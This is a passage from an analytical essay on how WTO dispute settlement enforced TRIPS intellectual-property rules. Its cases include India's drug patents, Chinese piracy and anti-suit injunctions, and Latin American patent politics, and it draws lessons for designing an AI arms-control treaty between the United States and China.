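| United States, Havana Club trademark (DS176) | EU, July 1999 | February 2002, after 31 months | Statute of December 2024 | The restriction now covers Americans as well |
| China, orders against foreign lawsuits (DS611) | EU, February 2022 | July 2025, after 41 months | Court notice of September 2025 | No known new orders by April 2026 |
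| China, worldwide royalties (DS632) | EU, January 2025 | Pending | None | Chinese courts still set worldwide rates |

### India supplies a missing law

The first American case concerned India's mailbox for drug patent applications. India had to give each stored application a filing date that would count later, and offer some applicants up to five years of exclusive sales while they waited. On the last day of 1994, India's president issued a temporary ordinance to set this up. It lapsed in March 1995 because parliament had not turned it into law. A bill then passed the lower house, stalled in the upper house, and lapsed when parliament dissolved in 1996.

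India's government said it had told patent offices to keep accepting applications anyway, and they had taken in more than 1,300 by February 1997. But it had never published the instruction, and India's Patents Act still told officials to refuse patents on medicines. When the United States complained, India replied that nobody had lost anything. The panel and the Appellate Body ruled against India because a rival drug company could one day have asked an Indian court to throw out the stored applications, so applicants needed a sound legal basis for their filing dates. The United States did not have to show that any application had been lost.

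India's parliament amended the act in March 1999, a few weeks before the 15-month compliance period ran out, and backdated the change to 1 January 1995. The mailbox held roughly 9,000 applications when India opened it in 2005.

This was close to the best case for WTO enforcement of TRIPS. The breach was a gap in a public statute, one act of parliament could fill it, and the United States could have sought permission to retaliate if India had done nothing. But India's government had already tried twice to pass the rule, so the ruling mostly gave ministers an argument to use against opponents in parliament. India also kept its full transition period and did not grant drug patents any earlier.

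### The evidence missing from the case against China

The second American case concerned China's thresholds for prosecuting piracy. In April 2007 a seller of pirated discs in China faced criminal charges only if he had at least 500 copies, sales of 50,000 yuan (about $6,500) or profits of 30,000 yuan. Smaller sellers risked administrative penalties such as fines. China had lowered the copy threshold from 1,000 only days before the complaint. The United States argued that a pirate with 499 discs was still safe from prosecution, whereas Article 61 covers all wilful piracy on a commercial scale.

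The panel took "commercial scale" to mean the magnitude or extent of typical commercial activity for a given product in a given market, so selling for profit was not enough by itself. The amount that qualifies therefore differs between discs and handbags, and between China and the United States. To win, the United States had to show that typical commercial activity for some product in China fell below the thresholds.

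The United States had relied heavily on press articles. The panel found that they were brief and uncorroborated, and that most gave only general statements or scattered facts. It ruled that the United States had not proved its claim, but it did not rule that the thresholds complied with TRIPS.

Better evidence would have required fieldwork. Suppose investigators had visited 300 disc stalls in five Chinese cities and found that a typical stall stocked 200 discs and sold 40 a week. Chinese prosecutors could add up a seller's unpunished sales over time, so that stall would pass 500 copies in about three months. The investigators would also have needed China's records of how often prosecutors did this. In October 2005 the United States, Japan and Switzerland had used Article 63.3 of TRIPS to request details of Chinese enforcement cases, but they got little in return.

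A state can escape a finding of weak enforcement by keeping poor records or withholding them. If China accused an American AI safety institute of approving dangerous models, a panel would have to know how many models the institute had tested, how many had failed and what happened next. A treaty would need to require those records and treat a government's refusal to produce them as a breach in itself.

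### Paper compliance

The United States did win two smaller points. China's copyright law denied protection to works that its censors had banned, and its customs service could auction seized counterfeits after removing the fake trademarks. China amended both rules in February and March 2010, just before its deadline. Neither change had much effect on piracy. The owner of a banned film could now sue pirates but still couldn't sell legal copies to compete with them. The customs ruling covered only imports, which made up well under one percent of the counterfeits that Chinese customs seized.

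The law professor Timothy Webster gave this kind of result its name in *Paper Compliance* (2014), an article on China's response to WTO rulings. Broadly, the charge is that China revises the offending text but protects the policy behind it. The best example comes from outside IP. In 2012 a panel ruled against Chinese restrictions on foreign companies that process card payments, and China's deadline to comply passed in July 2013. No American network got permission to clear domestic payments until 2020, when American Express did.

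The scholars Ma and Li have disputed the charge. China's defenders can fairly point out that a ruling obliges a state to fix only the measures the panel ruled against. In DS362, the panel ruled against a sentence in China's copyright law and a customs procedure, and China changed both on time. The claim about criminal thresholds failed, so China had no obligation under the ruling to change them.

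In DS362, the WTO case over China's enforcement of intellectual property rights, I think the piracy that continued after 2010 reflects the ruling's narrow scope more than a failure to carry it out.

 

The payments case fits Webster's charge better, because China opened the application process on paper and then took years to approve any applicant. Telling the two apart requires reading what the panel ordered before looking at what happened in the market.

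### Two rulings that the United States outwaited

A 1998 American law lets many bars, restaurants and shops play music from radio and television without paying the songwriters. About 70 percent of bars and restaurants and 45 percent of shops were small enough to qualify automatically, and larger ones could qualify if they limited their equipment. A WTO panel ruled in 2000 that this exception was too broad to be one of the "special cases" that TRIPS permits. Arbitrators later put the EU's loss at about €1.2 million a year. The United States paid $3.3 million into a fund for European musicians to cover the three years through 2004. It then stopped paying, and Congress has never changed the law.

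WTO rules require a state that has not complied with a ruling to report regularly on its progress. One such US report, *United States* (WTO, 2021), was addendum 192 in its series. In December 2025, the US administration again promised to "continue to confer" with the EU and Congress (USTR, *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute*, 2025). By July 2026, 26 years after the ruling, the series had reached addendum 247, and the EU replied that it would like to resolve the case as soon as possible (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026).

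This is hard to reconcile with the management view, because the ruling was clear and the United States has lawyers who could draft a one-page amendment. The enforcement view explains it easily, since €1.2 million a year is very little to pay to keep restaurant owners happy.

The Havana Club dispute began when Cuba confiscated a rum distillery in 1960. A Cuban state company later registered the Havana Club name in the United States and went into business with the French group Pernod Ricard, while Bacardi bought the original family's claim. Congress then passed Section 211, a law that stopped American courts from recognizing trademarks tied to confiscated Cuban businesses unless the original owner agreed. The Appellate Body accepted that the United States could have such a rule but objected that parts of the law treated foreigners worse than Americans.

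In December 2024, almost 23 years after the ruling, the United States enacted a law that extended the restriction to Americans. This ended the discrimination, but the Cuban-French venture that the EU had brought the case to help is no better off. By the December 2025 meeting, the United States had stopped reporting on the dispute.

### China withdraws a policy it never admitted

Phones have to follow shared technical standards to connect to a network, and following a standard means using hundreds of patented inventions. Companies that own these "standard-essential" patents promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, then argue with phone makers over what price is fair. The patent owner's main threat is to ask a court, say in Germany, to stop sales there until the phone maker pays.

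In 2020 Chinese courts began to take that threat away. A phone maker would ask a Chinese court to set the royalty and to issue an anti-suit injunction, which forbade the patent owner from suing anywhere else in the meantime. A court in Wuhan issued one for Xiaomi against the American company InterDigital and set a penalty of one million yuan a day for disobeying it.

The EU's complaint faced two difficulties. China denied having any such policy, and the injunctions concerned foreign patents, whereas members had usually understood TRIPS as a set of duties to protect IP at home. The panel agreed with the EU that an unwritten policy existed, but found that it broke only transparency rules. China IPR's *Implications of the Recent WTO Ruling on China's SEP Practices* (2025) noted that two of the panelists had also been involved in DS362.

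The EU appealed, and arbitrators reversed the main finding on 21 July 2025. They decided that when a member gives effect to TRIPS, as Article 1.1 requires, it must do so "without frustrating the functioning of the systems" that other members use to protect IP (quoted in van Engelen and Vade, *WTO Arbitration*, 2026). A German patent is worth less to its owner if a Chinese court can fine the owner for using it in Germany.

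China had 90 days to comply with the WTO ruling on its anti-suit policy, according to Rouse's *Chinese SEP Practices Under WTO Challenge* (2025). Its Supreme People's Court issued a notice after 64 days, on 23 September, withdrawing the policy "to the extent that it ever existed", according to ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy 'to the extent that it ever existed'* (2026). The European Commission claimed a win but said it would keep monitoring because the policy had been unwritten, according to EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal of its anti-suit* (2026).

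Mark Cohen, an American lawyer who has followed Chinese IP policy for decades, called the implementation partial in China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026). On 3 April 2026 he searched the websites of the Supreme People's Court and its IP tribunal but could not find the notice, though the Commission said it was online. Court materials also continued to restate the legal test for these injunctions and even celebrate them, and the Wuhan government had promoted the Xiaomi order as a world first. China had not taken systematic steps to publish such decisions either, though failing to publish the Xiaomi order was one of the breaches.

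Cohen also knew of no new Chinese injunctions of this kind since the ruling, which seems to me the most important fact in his account. He suspected the judges wanted to keep their options open. European courts had started issuing orders blocking foreign injunctions, and in 2025 an English court and a German division of Europe's Unified Patent Court issued orders against each other's proceedings in a case between InterDigital and Amazon. He also had some sympathy for China on publication because he thought the arbitrators' test for which rulings a member must publish was too flexible.

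The ruling probably changed conduct as well as legal text, though six or eight months without an injunction is a short period to judge from. Companies may have stopped asking for injunctions because Chinese courts could offer something nearly as useful.

### From blocking lawsuits to setting the price

A Chinese court can also decide what the phone maker should pay worldwide for a company's patents. Once a binding worldwide price exists, the patent owner has much less to gain by suing in Germany. This practice is older than the 2025 award, so China did not invent it to get around its defeat. Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* reports that the EU's second complaint cites a 2023 decision in which a Chongqing court set worldwide terms between Oppo and Nokia over Nokia's objections.

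The EU argued at the WTO on 19 March 2026 that owners can no longer enforce their non-Chinese patents in the countries that granted them, or freely negotiate licences there (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the special DSB meeting, 19 March 2026*, 2026). WTO members set up a panel that day. China had blocked the EU's first request in February, but a second request is in practice granted automatically (The Express Tribune, *WTO to examine EU complaint over China high-tech patents*).

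European courts do some of the same things, which makes this complaint harder to win. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, the EU's top court has allowed a court in a defendant's home country to decide whether the defendant infringed non-EU patents. German courts will stop a company's sales unless it accepts a worldwide licence, which indirectly forces global terms on it. The EU could answer that the patent owner chose to sue in those cases, whereas in China someone else takes the owner to court. China could reply that the owner had already consented by promising to license on fair terms, and that a court is only interpreting that promise.

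On 1 May 2026, six weeks after members set up the panel, the Chongqing Intermediate People's Court and the English High Court each set worldwide terms in the same patent dispute between Samsung and the Chinese company ZTE, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Competing Global FRAND Determinations* (2026). The English judge decided Samsung owed ZTE $392 million. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) reported that a Munich court, ruling within days of them, said it would have set $640 million. The choice between London and Munich was therefore worth about $250 million. ZTE owned the patents in this case and Samsung was paying, so a low Chinese rate would have hurt a Chinese company.

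The panel was still working in October, when Comparative Patent Remedies' *Hernández on Judicial Extraterritoriality* (2026) described a new paper by Francisco Hernández Fernández on whether the reasoning in the first case extends to the second. He reads the award as a limited rule against frustrating other countries' systems, not as a ban on judging disputes that involve foreign patents. If this panel takes as long as the one in DS611, it will report around mid-2028.

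An AI treaty could run into the same difficulty. If it forbade a government to order its laboratories to withhold test results from foreign inspectors, the government might use export licences or secrecy law to keep the results from them instead. The other side would then have to start again with a new complaint, unless the treaty banned any government measure that had this effect.

### What delay is worth

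China's injunctions began in August 2020, and the policy formally ended in September 2025. Nobody will compensate patent owners for those five years. An owner that accepted a low royalty because of an injunction still has that royalty. WTO remedies, as Brewster explained, apply only to future conduct. India's backdated statute was an exception, and it worked because a legislature can restore a filing date.

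Suppose a breach earns a state $10 million a year, the case takes five years, and the state complies on the last permitted day. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the detection-lag model, those gains are worth about $41 million on the day the breach begins, and the state pays no penalty. Repaying all $50 million at the end wouldn't cancel the gain, because $50 million five years away is worth only about $29.5 million on that first day. The state would still be more than $11 million better off. To break even, it would have to repay about $69 million, which includes interest of about 11 percent a year. If there were any chance that nobody would complain, the repayment would have to be larger to cancel the expected gain.

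In 2000 a panel tried to remedy a past violation by telling Australia to recover a subsidy of A$30 million from a maker of leather for car seats. Other governments objected strongly, and the United States, which had brought the case, settled for A$7.2 million. Later panels have not followed the example, perhaps because every government expects to be the defendant at some point.

The WTO also cannot order a state to stop the disputed conduct while a case is under way. This is tolerable in a trade treaty because a lost royalty is only a financial loss. If a state trained a banned AI model during a five-year case, it could delete the weights at the end, but its engineers would still remember what they had learned.

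### Permission to copy

Small countries have a further problem because tariffs on a large opponent mostly hurt the country imposing them. Ecuador won a case against the EU's rules on banana imports, but it bought so little from Europe that tariffs would barely have affected the EU, while making machinery more expensive for Ecuadorian companies. In 2000 arbitrators let Ecuador retaliate for up to $201.6 million a year, partly by suspending its TRIPS duties toward Europeans. It could have stopped protecting their sound recordings, industrial designs and geographical names, and copying these would have lowered prices in Ecuador, unlike a tariff.

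Antigua and Barbuda won a similar right after the United States shut Antiguan online gambling companies out of the American market. It had asked for $3.4 billion a year, but arbitrators allowed $21 million. WTO members authorized the retaliation in January 2013, and Antigua talked about setting up a website to sell American films and music without paying the owners. The United States called this government-authorized piracy and warned that it would hurt the chances of a settlement.

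Brazil gained the most from threatening to suspend IP rights. After it won a case against American cotton subsidies, it was allowed to retaliate for about $830 million in 2010, including roughly $240 million in services and IP. It published lists of the goods that would face higher tariffs and the IP rights it might suspend. Within weeks, the United States offered to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers. The American subsidies continued for several years, until Congress changed the programs in 2014 and Brazil dropped the case for a final payment of $300 million.

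Ecuador, Antigua and Brazil all had permission to suspend IP rights, but none of them ever did. Ecuador settled in 2001, and Antigua has had its permission for almost fourteen years. One reason is that the copies would be hard to sell abroad, because owners keep their rights in every other country. Foreign investors might also leave, and someone would have to decide whether to measure $21 million of free films by the shop price or the unpaid licence fee. Brazil's threat was credible because it came with much larger tariffs, so we can't say how much the IP list added.

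WTO-style retaliation would work badly in an AI treaty because it lets the injured state stop keeping its own promises. If China broke a compute limit and the treaty released the United States from the same limit, both countries would be training dangerous models. Retaliation would have to be in another area, such as trade or access to chips.

### An appeal with nobody to hear it

The Appellate Body has been out of action since 2019, so a state that loses before a panel can stall the case by appealing. Saudi Arabia did this in 2020 after Qatar won a TRIPS ruling against it. In February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling for China on American clean-energy tax credits, on the same day that it blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). By 24 November it had blocked them 102 times,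 although 132 members supported the appointments (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States says the Appellate Body had invented obligations that members never accepted.

Governments still file WTO complaints. They filed 13 in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*. At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on the American tariffs that followed two Section 301 investigations, and the United States blocked the request. Brazil will get its panel if it asks again. But if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal, and Brazil may never get legal permission to retaliate.

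Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose participants agree in advance to send appeals against one another to arbitrators. The EU and China both belong, which allowed DS611 to reach a final award about three months after the EU appealed. Without the arrangement, the EU would have lost on its main claim, with no functioning body to hear its appeal. China lost under a procedure it had joined voluntarily, so its quick response is weak evidence of how it would treat a tribunal it had been forced to accept.

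The United States has not joined the substitute appeals arrangement and has doubts about it. At the December 2025 meeting, USTR cited another member's complaint that the DS611 arbitrators were "making up new rights and obligations", though it took no position on the substance. Members are discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would remove the need for an appeals body.

For now, no WTO ruling can bind the United States or China in a case between them unless the loser chooses not to appeal. An AI treaty that copied the WTO's original design would have the same weakness, since either country could disable the tribunal by refusing to appoint judges. To guard against this, drafters could let judges stay until they are replaced, or have an outside body fill seats left empty for a fixed time. The two countries would have to agree to such a rule before knowing which would be the first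 to lose a case.

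## Did domestic interests decide which rules were enforced?

India's mailbox bill stalled in parliament, and American restaurant owners kept a music exemption that a WTO panel had ruled against. On the domestic-interest view, such resistance from inside a country is normal, because governments mostly carry out the treaty rules that organized groups at home want. A fair test of this view has to identify those groups before looking at the outcome. Medicine patents are a good test case because the companies on each side are easy to identify.

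### One demand, three laws

In 1987 the association of American drug makers told the US government that it most wanted better patent protection in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and India. *Coalitions and Compliance* (Shadlen, 2017) uses interviews, archives and press reports to compare what the three Latin American countries did next. None of the three allowed patents on medicines in the late 1980s, and all faced heavy American pressure. In the 1990s all three had presidents who wanted to satisfy the US government, but their countries' patent laws ended up different.

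Mexico changed its law first, in 1991. It also offered "pipeline" patents, which TRIPS doesn't require. These cover drugs that companies had invented before the law changed but had not yet brought to market. Brazil included them in its 1996 law, while Argentina did only the minimum TRIPS required.

Argentina's strong drug companies used their contacts in health services and pharmacies to build an alliance against President Carlos Menem's plans for drug patents, according to Green's (2018) review of the book *Coalitions and Compliance*. Menem lost on drug patents but got his way on nearly everything else in the 1990s, Shadlen told Intellectual Property Watch in *How International IP Policy Reconfigured National Politics*. In Mexico, local drug companies accepted the new patent law in return for favorable rules on government purchasing. Green's claim that this failed to prevent their extinction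 is an exaggeration, but they did shrink badly.

Brazil's drug makers were weaker than Argentina's, but they found allies among social movements that objected to patents on living things, and they delayed and diluted the patent law. *Coalitional Clash, Export Mobilization, and Executive Agency*, the book's chapter on Brazil, explains that the government eventually won by recruiting exporters. A shoe manufacturer, for example, cares about drug patents only when the United States threatens to put tariffs on its shoes because of them.

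To measure how easily a government can recruit such companies, Shadlen uses the share of the country's exports that enter the United States under preferences Washington can withdraw. Suppose two countries each send 20 percent of their exports there. If the preferences cover half of those goods for the first country and a tenth for the second, the shares are 10 percent and 2 percent. A threat to withdraw them would put five times as large a share of the first country's exports at risk. Argentina was closer to the second case, so Menem had few exporters to recruit.

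Reporting from the time supports Shadlen's account of these alliances. In November 1995, before Brazil had passed its law, Multinational Monitor (1995), a magazine critical of big companies, reported that both presidents were pushing American-style bills and that legislators, consumers and "especially, domestic drug makers" were resisting. The magazine was partisan, but its report could not have been fitted to the outcome.

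### Brazil and Mexico go separate ways

Brazil and Mexico began with similar patent laws, so their later actions make a cleaner comparison. *The Politics of Patents and Drugs in Brazil and Mexico* (Shadlen 2009) traces the split between them to the late 1990s. Brazil had promised free AIDS treatment to everyone who needed it. Treatment cost nearly $5,000 per patient a year, and AIDS drugs took up a third of the health ministry's drug budget even though hardly any of them were patented yet. Newer drugs would be patented, so the ministry set out to change the patent system.

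From 1999 Brazil made compulsory licences easier to issue and gave the health ministry's regulator a say over drug patents. By July 2008 the patent office had sent the regulator 1,092 applications. It refused only 53. But 42 percent of the 752 it approved went through only after the applicant had narrowed its claims, which comes to about 316 patents. Counting refusals alone would miss most of the effect. (Brazil abolished this second review in 2021.)

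Brazilian drug companies defended the changes against attacks from foreign ones. They still had about a quarter of the market, sold generics to the state and ran their own trade associations. A lawyer who advised one of those associations drafted the 2003 directive on compulsory licences. Health officials also brought in the industry ministry and the national development bank, which rarely talked to each other, and used public purchasing to involve private companies (Shadlen, 2019).

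Mexico also set out to loosen its drug patent rules, but ended up tightening them. In December 2002 a Green Party deputy, whose uncle owned a chain of cheap pharmacies, proposed cutting patents to ten years for drugs against serious diseases. That would have broken TRIPS, so a committee of the lower house rewrote the bill to make compulsory licences easier to get, much as Brazil had. Foreign drug companies, their lawyers, the US Trade Representative and several embassies then lobbied legislators heavily with letters and visits. The law that passed in 2004 made compulsory licences harder to get than before. Mexico also told its health regulator to refuse approval to generics while a patent was in force. Abbott later charged more than five times as much for one AIDS drug in Mexico as in Brazil.

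Most Mexican drug makers did not get involved, though many would have gained from the original bill. Nearly two-thirds of the country's makers of drug ingredients disappeared between 1987 and 1998, and local companies had less than 15 percent of drug sales. By then, their main association alternated its presidency between Mexican and foreign firms.

Mexico's membership of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) explains the difference only indirectly. NAFTA would have allowed every one of Brazil's reforms, but freer trade and early patents had left Mexico with fewer companies that might have supported reform. Ideology explains little of the difference, since Brazil's changes began under Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who had championed the strict law of 1996.

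However, this comparison can't separate two possible causes. Brazil had both a health ministry with an urgent reason to act and local companies to back it, while Mexico had neither. Shadlen argues that a determined Mexican health minister would still have failed for lack of allies. That is believable, but no Mexican minister tried, so it is untested.

### India writes a narrow patent law

India's drug industry was much stronger than Brazil's. A 1970 law abolished patents on medicines themselves and left only short ones on the methods of making them, so Indian chemists learned to make new drugs by different methods. Foreign companies' share of the Indian drug market fell from about two-thirds in 1970 to under a quarter in 2004. If domestic interests decided which rules were enforced, India should have introduced drug patents as late as it could and kept them as narrow as it could.

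Domestic interests shaped the patent law India passed to comply with TRIPS. India used its whole transition period and brought in drug patents on 1 January 2005. The government needed left-wing parties' votes to pass the law, and those parties, patient groups and generic makers all wanted safeguards. One safeguard let companies that were already selling a drug go on selling it after someone else obtained a patent, as long as they paid a reasonable royalty. Under another, Section 3(d), a new form of a known substance does not count as an invention unless it works significantly better.

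Section 3(d) targets the common strategy of patenting a molecule and, years later, patenting a particular salt or crystal form of it, which can keep generics out after the first patent expires. Novartis applied in 1998 for an Indian patent on a crystal form of imatinib, the leukemia drug it sells as Glivec. The patent office refused in 2006, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal on 1 April 2013. Novartis had shown that the body absorbed about 30 percent more of the new form. The court held that a medicine's efficacy is its power to treat disease, and that better absorption doesn't count without evidence that patients do better. Glivec cost about $2,600 a month at the time, and Indian copies cost about $175.

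Many lawyers think Section 3(d) uses flexibility that TRIPS allows. TRIPS requires patents for inventions that are new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial use, but it defines none of those terms, and Article 1.1 lets members choose how to implement the agreement. India can say that it has only decided how large an inventive step must be. Critics answer that Section 3(d) adds a fourth test, and that TRIPS forbids discrimination between fields of technology. Defenders reply that a government may address a problem that arises mainly in one industry, and a WTO panel said something similar in a case involving Canada in 2000. No panel has ruled on Section 3(d) itself. An Indian court told Novartis in 2007 that the WTO was the place to argue that the section violates TRIPS, but neither Switzerland nor the United States has brought a case there.

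India's drug makers influenced how the country complied more than whether it complied. However, India's one clear breach, its failure to pass a mailbox law, came from the same opposition in parliament.

India's film industry, by contrast, wanted protection. In 2004 Tamil Nadu, home to one of the country's largest film industries, added video pirates to a law that lets police hold dangerous offenders for up to a year without trial. Maharashtra, where Bollywood is based, did the same in 2009. TRIPS does not require anything like this. Neither a shortage of police nor resentment of TRIPS would explain why a state went so far to protect films while the country kept drug patents narrow. But films remained easy to pirate, so winning a harsh law does not always mean an industry can get it enforced.

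### China: the officials who ran the raids

In China the conflict was mostly between levels of government. Ministries in Beijing wrote the rules, but city and county governments paid and promoted the officials who carried out raids and, for a long time, the judges. A factory that made fake motorcycle parts might employ half a town, and an official who closed it would cut the tax revenue that paid his salary. Local officials could instead fine the factory less than it earned in a week, warn the owner before a raid, or decline to pass the case to the police. The law professor Daniel Chow described wholesale markets that were full of counterfeits, where the agency responsible for trademarks had built the market and collected fees from the stalls.

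Andrew Mertha's *The Politics of Piracy* (2005) found that American pressure changed China's national laws but rarely reached the officials who enforced them. Trademark enforcement worked better than copyright enforcement because two agencies competed to do it, and foreign brand owners hired investigators who gave those agencies finished cases. Copyright offices had few staff and little reason to act. Martin Dimitrov's *Piracy and the State* (2009) found that China carried out an enormous number of raids, many in short campaigns prompted by foreign complaints. He found steadier and fairer enforcement in patents, where there was less foreign pressure. This counts against the view that more pressure means better enforcement, though patent cases also involve fewer and larger companies than street piracy does.

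### Copiers become owners

Chinese applicants filed about 30,000 applications for invention patents at home in 2001, fewer than foreigners did. By 2011 they filed more than 400,000, and China's patent office was the busiest in the world. These numbers overstate how much Chinese inventors achieved, because local governments paid people to file and many of the patents were worthless. But some were valuable, and Huawei earned about $560 million from licensing in 2022.

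China also opened specialized IP courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in late 2014, and in 2019 a tribunal of the Supreme People's Court began hearing appeals in technical patent cases from the whole country. A company that lost such a case to a locally favored employer could now appeal to a national court instead of a provincial one. Foreign-related cases made up more than 10 percent of the tribunal's cases from 2020 to 2022, according to Covington's *Multinationals Need to Watch Patent Litigation in China Courts* (2023).

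China's support for patents remained uneven even after Chinese companies came to own them. Huawei and ZTE collect royalties, while Xiaomi mostly pays them. The Chinese court orders against foreign lawsuits that the EU challenged in DS611 helped phone makers and hurt patent owners. Support for a rule can therefore grow in one part of an industry while another part still gets help avoiding it.

### What the win rates show

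Foreigners win most of their cases in Chinese courts, which suggests that the courts don't favor local companies. Mark Cohen collected several court figures in China IPR's *Patent Litigation, Local Protectionism and Empiricism* (2016), and two other sets of cases, both limited to patents, point the same way. Asia IP's *Data* (2016) reported one of them, from a database run by the law firm Rouse. Written Description's *Some Transparency into Chinese Patent* (2017) summarized the other, Renjun Bian's study of every patent infringement judgment from 2014 that local courts had made public.

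| Cases | Sample | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| Patent suits by foreigners, 2006–14 (Asia IP) | 346 | 82 percent, about the same as in purely domestic cases |
| All published patent infringement judgments, 2014 (Written Description) | 1,663 | 80 percent for all plaintiffs, higher for foreigners |
| IP cases involving foreigners, Shanghai, 2009–13 (China IPR) | 447 | 85 percent for foreigners |
| IP cases, one Beijing court, 2006–10 (China IPR) | 2,691 | 55 percent for foreigners, counting partial wins |
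| IP cases, Beijing IP Court, 2015 (China IPR) | Not stated | 100 percent for foreigners, 72 percent for all plaintiffs |

Bian's later thesis, *Empirical Study of Patent Infringement and Validity Cases in China*, extended the work to 2016 and again found that foreign owners won more often and received much higher damages.

Cohen doubts that this disproves local protection, mainly because foreigners choose their cases. Rouse's *Exploring the Chinese Litigation Landscape* counted 24 foreign cases among 791 new patent cases in six months, or 3 percent. Suppose 100 foreign companies have grievances. Twenty have excellent cases, sue, and win 17. The other 80 would win only 24, so they don't sue. The published win rate would be 85 percent, although the courts would have sided with foreigners in just 41 of the 100 disputes. Cohen also thinks big foreign employers may enjoy some local protection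 themselves, and that sensible plaintiffs sue where they have it.

The other problem is missing judgments. Chinese courts began publishing most decisions only in 2014, and between 2016 and 2019 the public database held about 59 percent of cases. Suppose a court publishes 60 of every 100 judgments and plaintiffs win 80 percent of those, or 48. Depending on the other 40, the true win rate could be from 48 to 88 percent. Courts also don't leave cases out at random. Cohen names two important unpublished cases, both of which foreigners lost, and the DS611 arbitrators later faulted China for failing to publish an important ruling.

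Appeals may be more revealing, because the foreign and domestic parties being compared have all won once already. In Cohen's earlier, unpublished work on Rouse's database, higher courts overturned about 30 percent of the foreign wins they heard on appeal and 17 percent of the domestic ones. Foreigners may bring harder cases. The gap would still be odd if local bias were the main problem, since higher courts should be less beholden to a town's employers. It would make more sense if large Chinese companies had influence at higher levels.

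### Did outside pressure create these groups?

The evidence so far could also mean that domestic groups mattered but that foreign governments had shaped them. Shadlen largely accepts this. He argues that hardly any developing country would have rewritten its patent law without outside pressure, and that this pressure then changed domestic politics by winning over exporters in Brazil and shrinking the local drug industry in Mexico.

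Argentina's drug industry was still mostly domestically owned at the start of this century, according to Duarte (2023), in *Latin American medicine*, and for decades the industry kept patent law close to the minimum. On 5 February 2026 Argentina signed a trade agreement with the United States. In March it repealed its strict 2012 guidelines for examining drug patents, according to Martínez Zuviría, Mitelman and colleagues (2026), in *The evolution of the protection of pharmaceutical patents in Argentina*. It had also promised to submit the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets inventors seek protection in many countries through one application, to its congress by the end of April. The treaty had been stalled since the Senate first approved it in 1998.

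Local companies got something at each step. The March resolution lets them keep selling copies already on the market without paying anything. In early July the government was still holding the treaty back until Washington confirmed tariff relief, including the end of duties on 1,675 products (Celichini, *El Gobierno espera garantías de EE.UU. sobre los aranceles*, 2026). A week later it added a change that local laboratories had demanded (Chmois, *El Gobierno interviene en la pulseada de la industria farmacéutica*, 2026). The Senate gave final approval on 19 November by 47 votes to 22 (La Nación, *El oficialismo aprobó la adhesión al tratado sobre patentes*, 2026).

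Hurtado (2026), in *Corso de patentes*, an opinion piece against the treaty, attributes the change to relentless American pressure and describes the big Argentine laboratories as negotiating the terms of their surrender. American pressure may explain why the law moved forward in 2026, after 28 years, but it doesn't explain the exemptions, which the US government had no reason to want. Local industry seems to have decided how much would change, even if foreign pressure forced the change itself.

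The timing of the exporters' lobbying could distinguish the two readings more firmly. If American threats created Brazil's pro-patent exporters, their associations should have ignored drug patents before the first threat, lobbied hardest when tariffs looked likely, and lost interest afterward. Dated letters and minutes would show whether they did. Brazil began loosening its law in 1999, three years after exporters had helped to pass it, which is consistent with their having supported it only to protect exports such as shoes. If the exporters were already complaining about weak patents in 1985, the threats would explain less of their support.

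In China, the timing points more toward domestic causes. American tariff threats peaked between 1991 and 1996 and concerned discs, software and medicines, but the large rise in Chinese patents came after 2000 and was strong in telecoms equipment. Foreign companies still contributed, since Cisco's 2003 lawsuit against Huawei showed why a company needs its own patents. From 2017 China also added specialized IP court divisions in other cities, a few at a time. A researcher could check whether outsiders began winning more often against local companies when a city got its new judges or when its own companies acquired valuable patents. The study would need complete court records, because a city that starts publishing more of its judgments can appear to have changed how it rules.

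### When a treaty gains defenders at home

In these cases, organized companies supported compliance when they owned something the rule protected, like Tamil film producers and Huawei, or would lose a market if their government broke it, like Brazil's exporters. Owners are more dependable supporters because their interest continues after any particular threat ends. Both groups also need influence over the officials who apply the rule. Chinese patent holders lacked that influence as long as a rival's home town paid the judge.

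Rules can also take hold by eliminating the companies that oppose them, as in Mexico, where few independent drug makers were left to object by 2003. That took more than a decade and destroyed much of an industry. Drafters of an AI treaty probably can't wait that long, and leading laboratories are unlikely to decline without resisting. The drafters would do better to identify, before anyone signs, which companies in each country would lose money if their own government broke the treaty.

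## Does the TRIPS record apply to strategic rivals?

Most TRIPS disputes were about money, and many were between a rich country and a poorer one. The United States and China would sign an AI treaty as military rivals, each able to do the other serious harm. The disputes over Argentina's drug makers and China's disc factories may be a poor guide to how either government would behave under such a treaty.

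### When the gain outlasts the penalty

A breach of TRIPS costs companies sales, and a later payment or change in the law can repair much of the damage, as India's backdated statute did. A government that secretly trained an AI model far more capable than its rival's might gain better cyber weapons, faster research and a head start on the next model, and a later statute could not undo those gains.

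The detection-lag model assumes that the cheater's yearly gain, g, ends when the others respond and impose the yearly loss, s. Suppose instead that the cheater keeps an advantage worth w a year after the others respond. Its net loss is then s − w a year, and as long as w is smaller than s, compliance pays only if

d^L ≥ g / (g + s − w).

With d at 0.9 and a yearly gain equal to the yearly penalty (g = s), the longest tolerable lags are as follows.

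| Advantage the cheater keeps each year | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years |
| Half of the penalty | 3.8 years |
| Nine-tenths of the penalty | 11 months |
| As much as the penalty, or more | None |

In the last row, even a swift penalty after the breach wouldn't deter it. The other states would have to stop the cheater before it gained the advantage, and they might have little time. The chip figures in the If Anyone Builds It draft imply that 1,600 H100s would reach the banned amount of training in about a week. The WTO gives an accused government ten days just to answer a request for talks.

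A lasting lead could also shrink s, because a country with much stronger cyber weapons is harder to punish.

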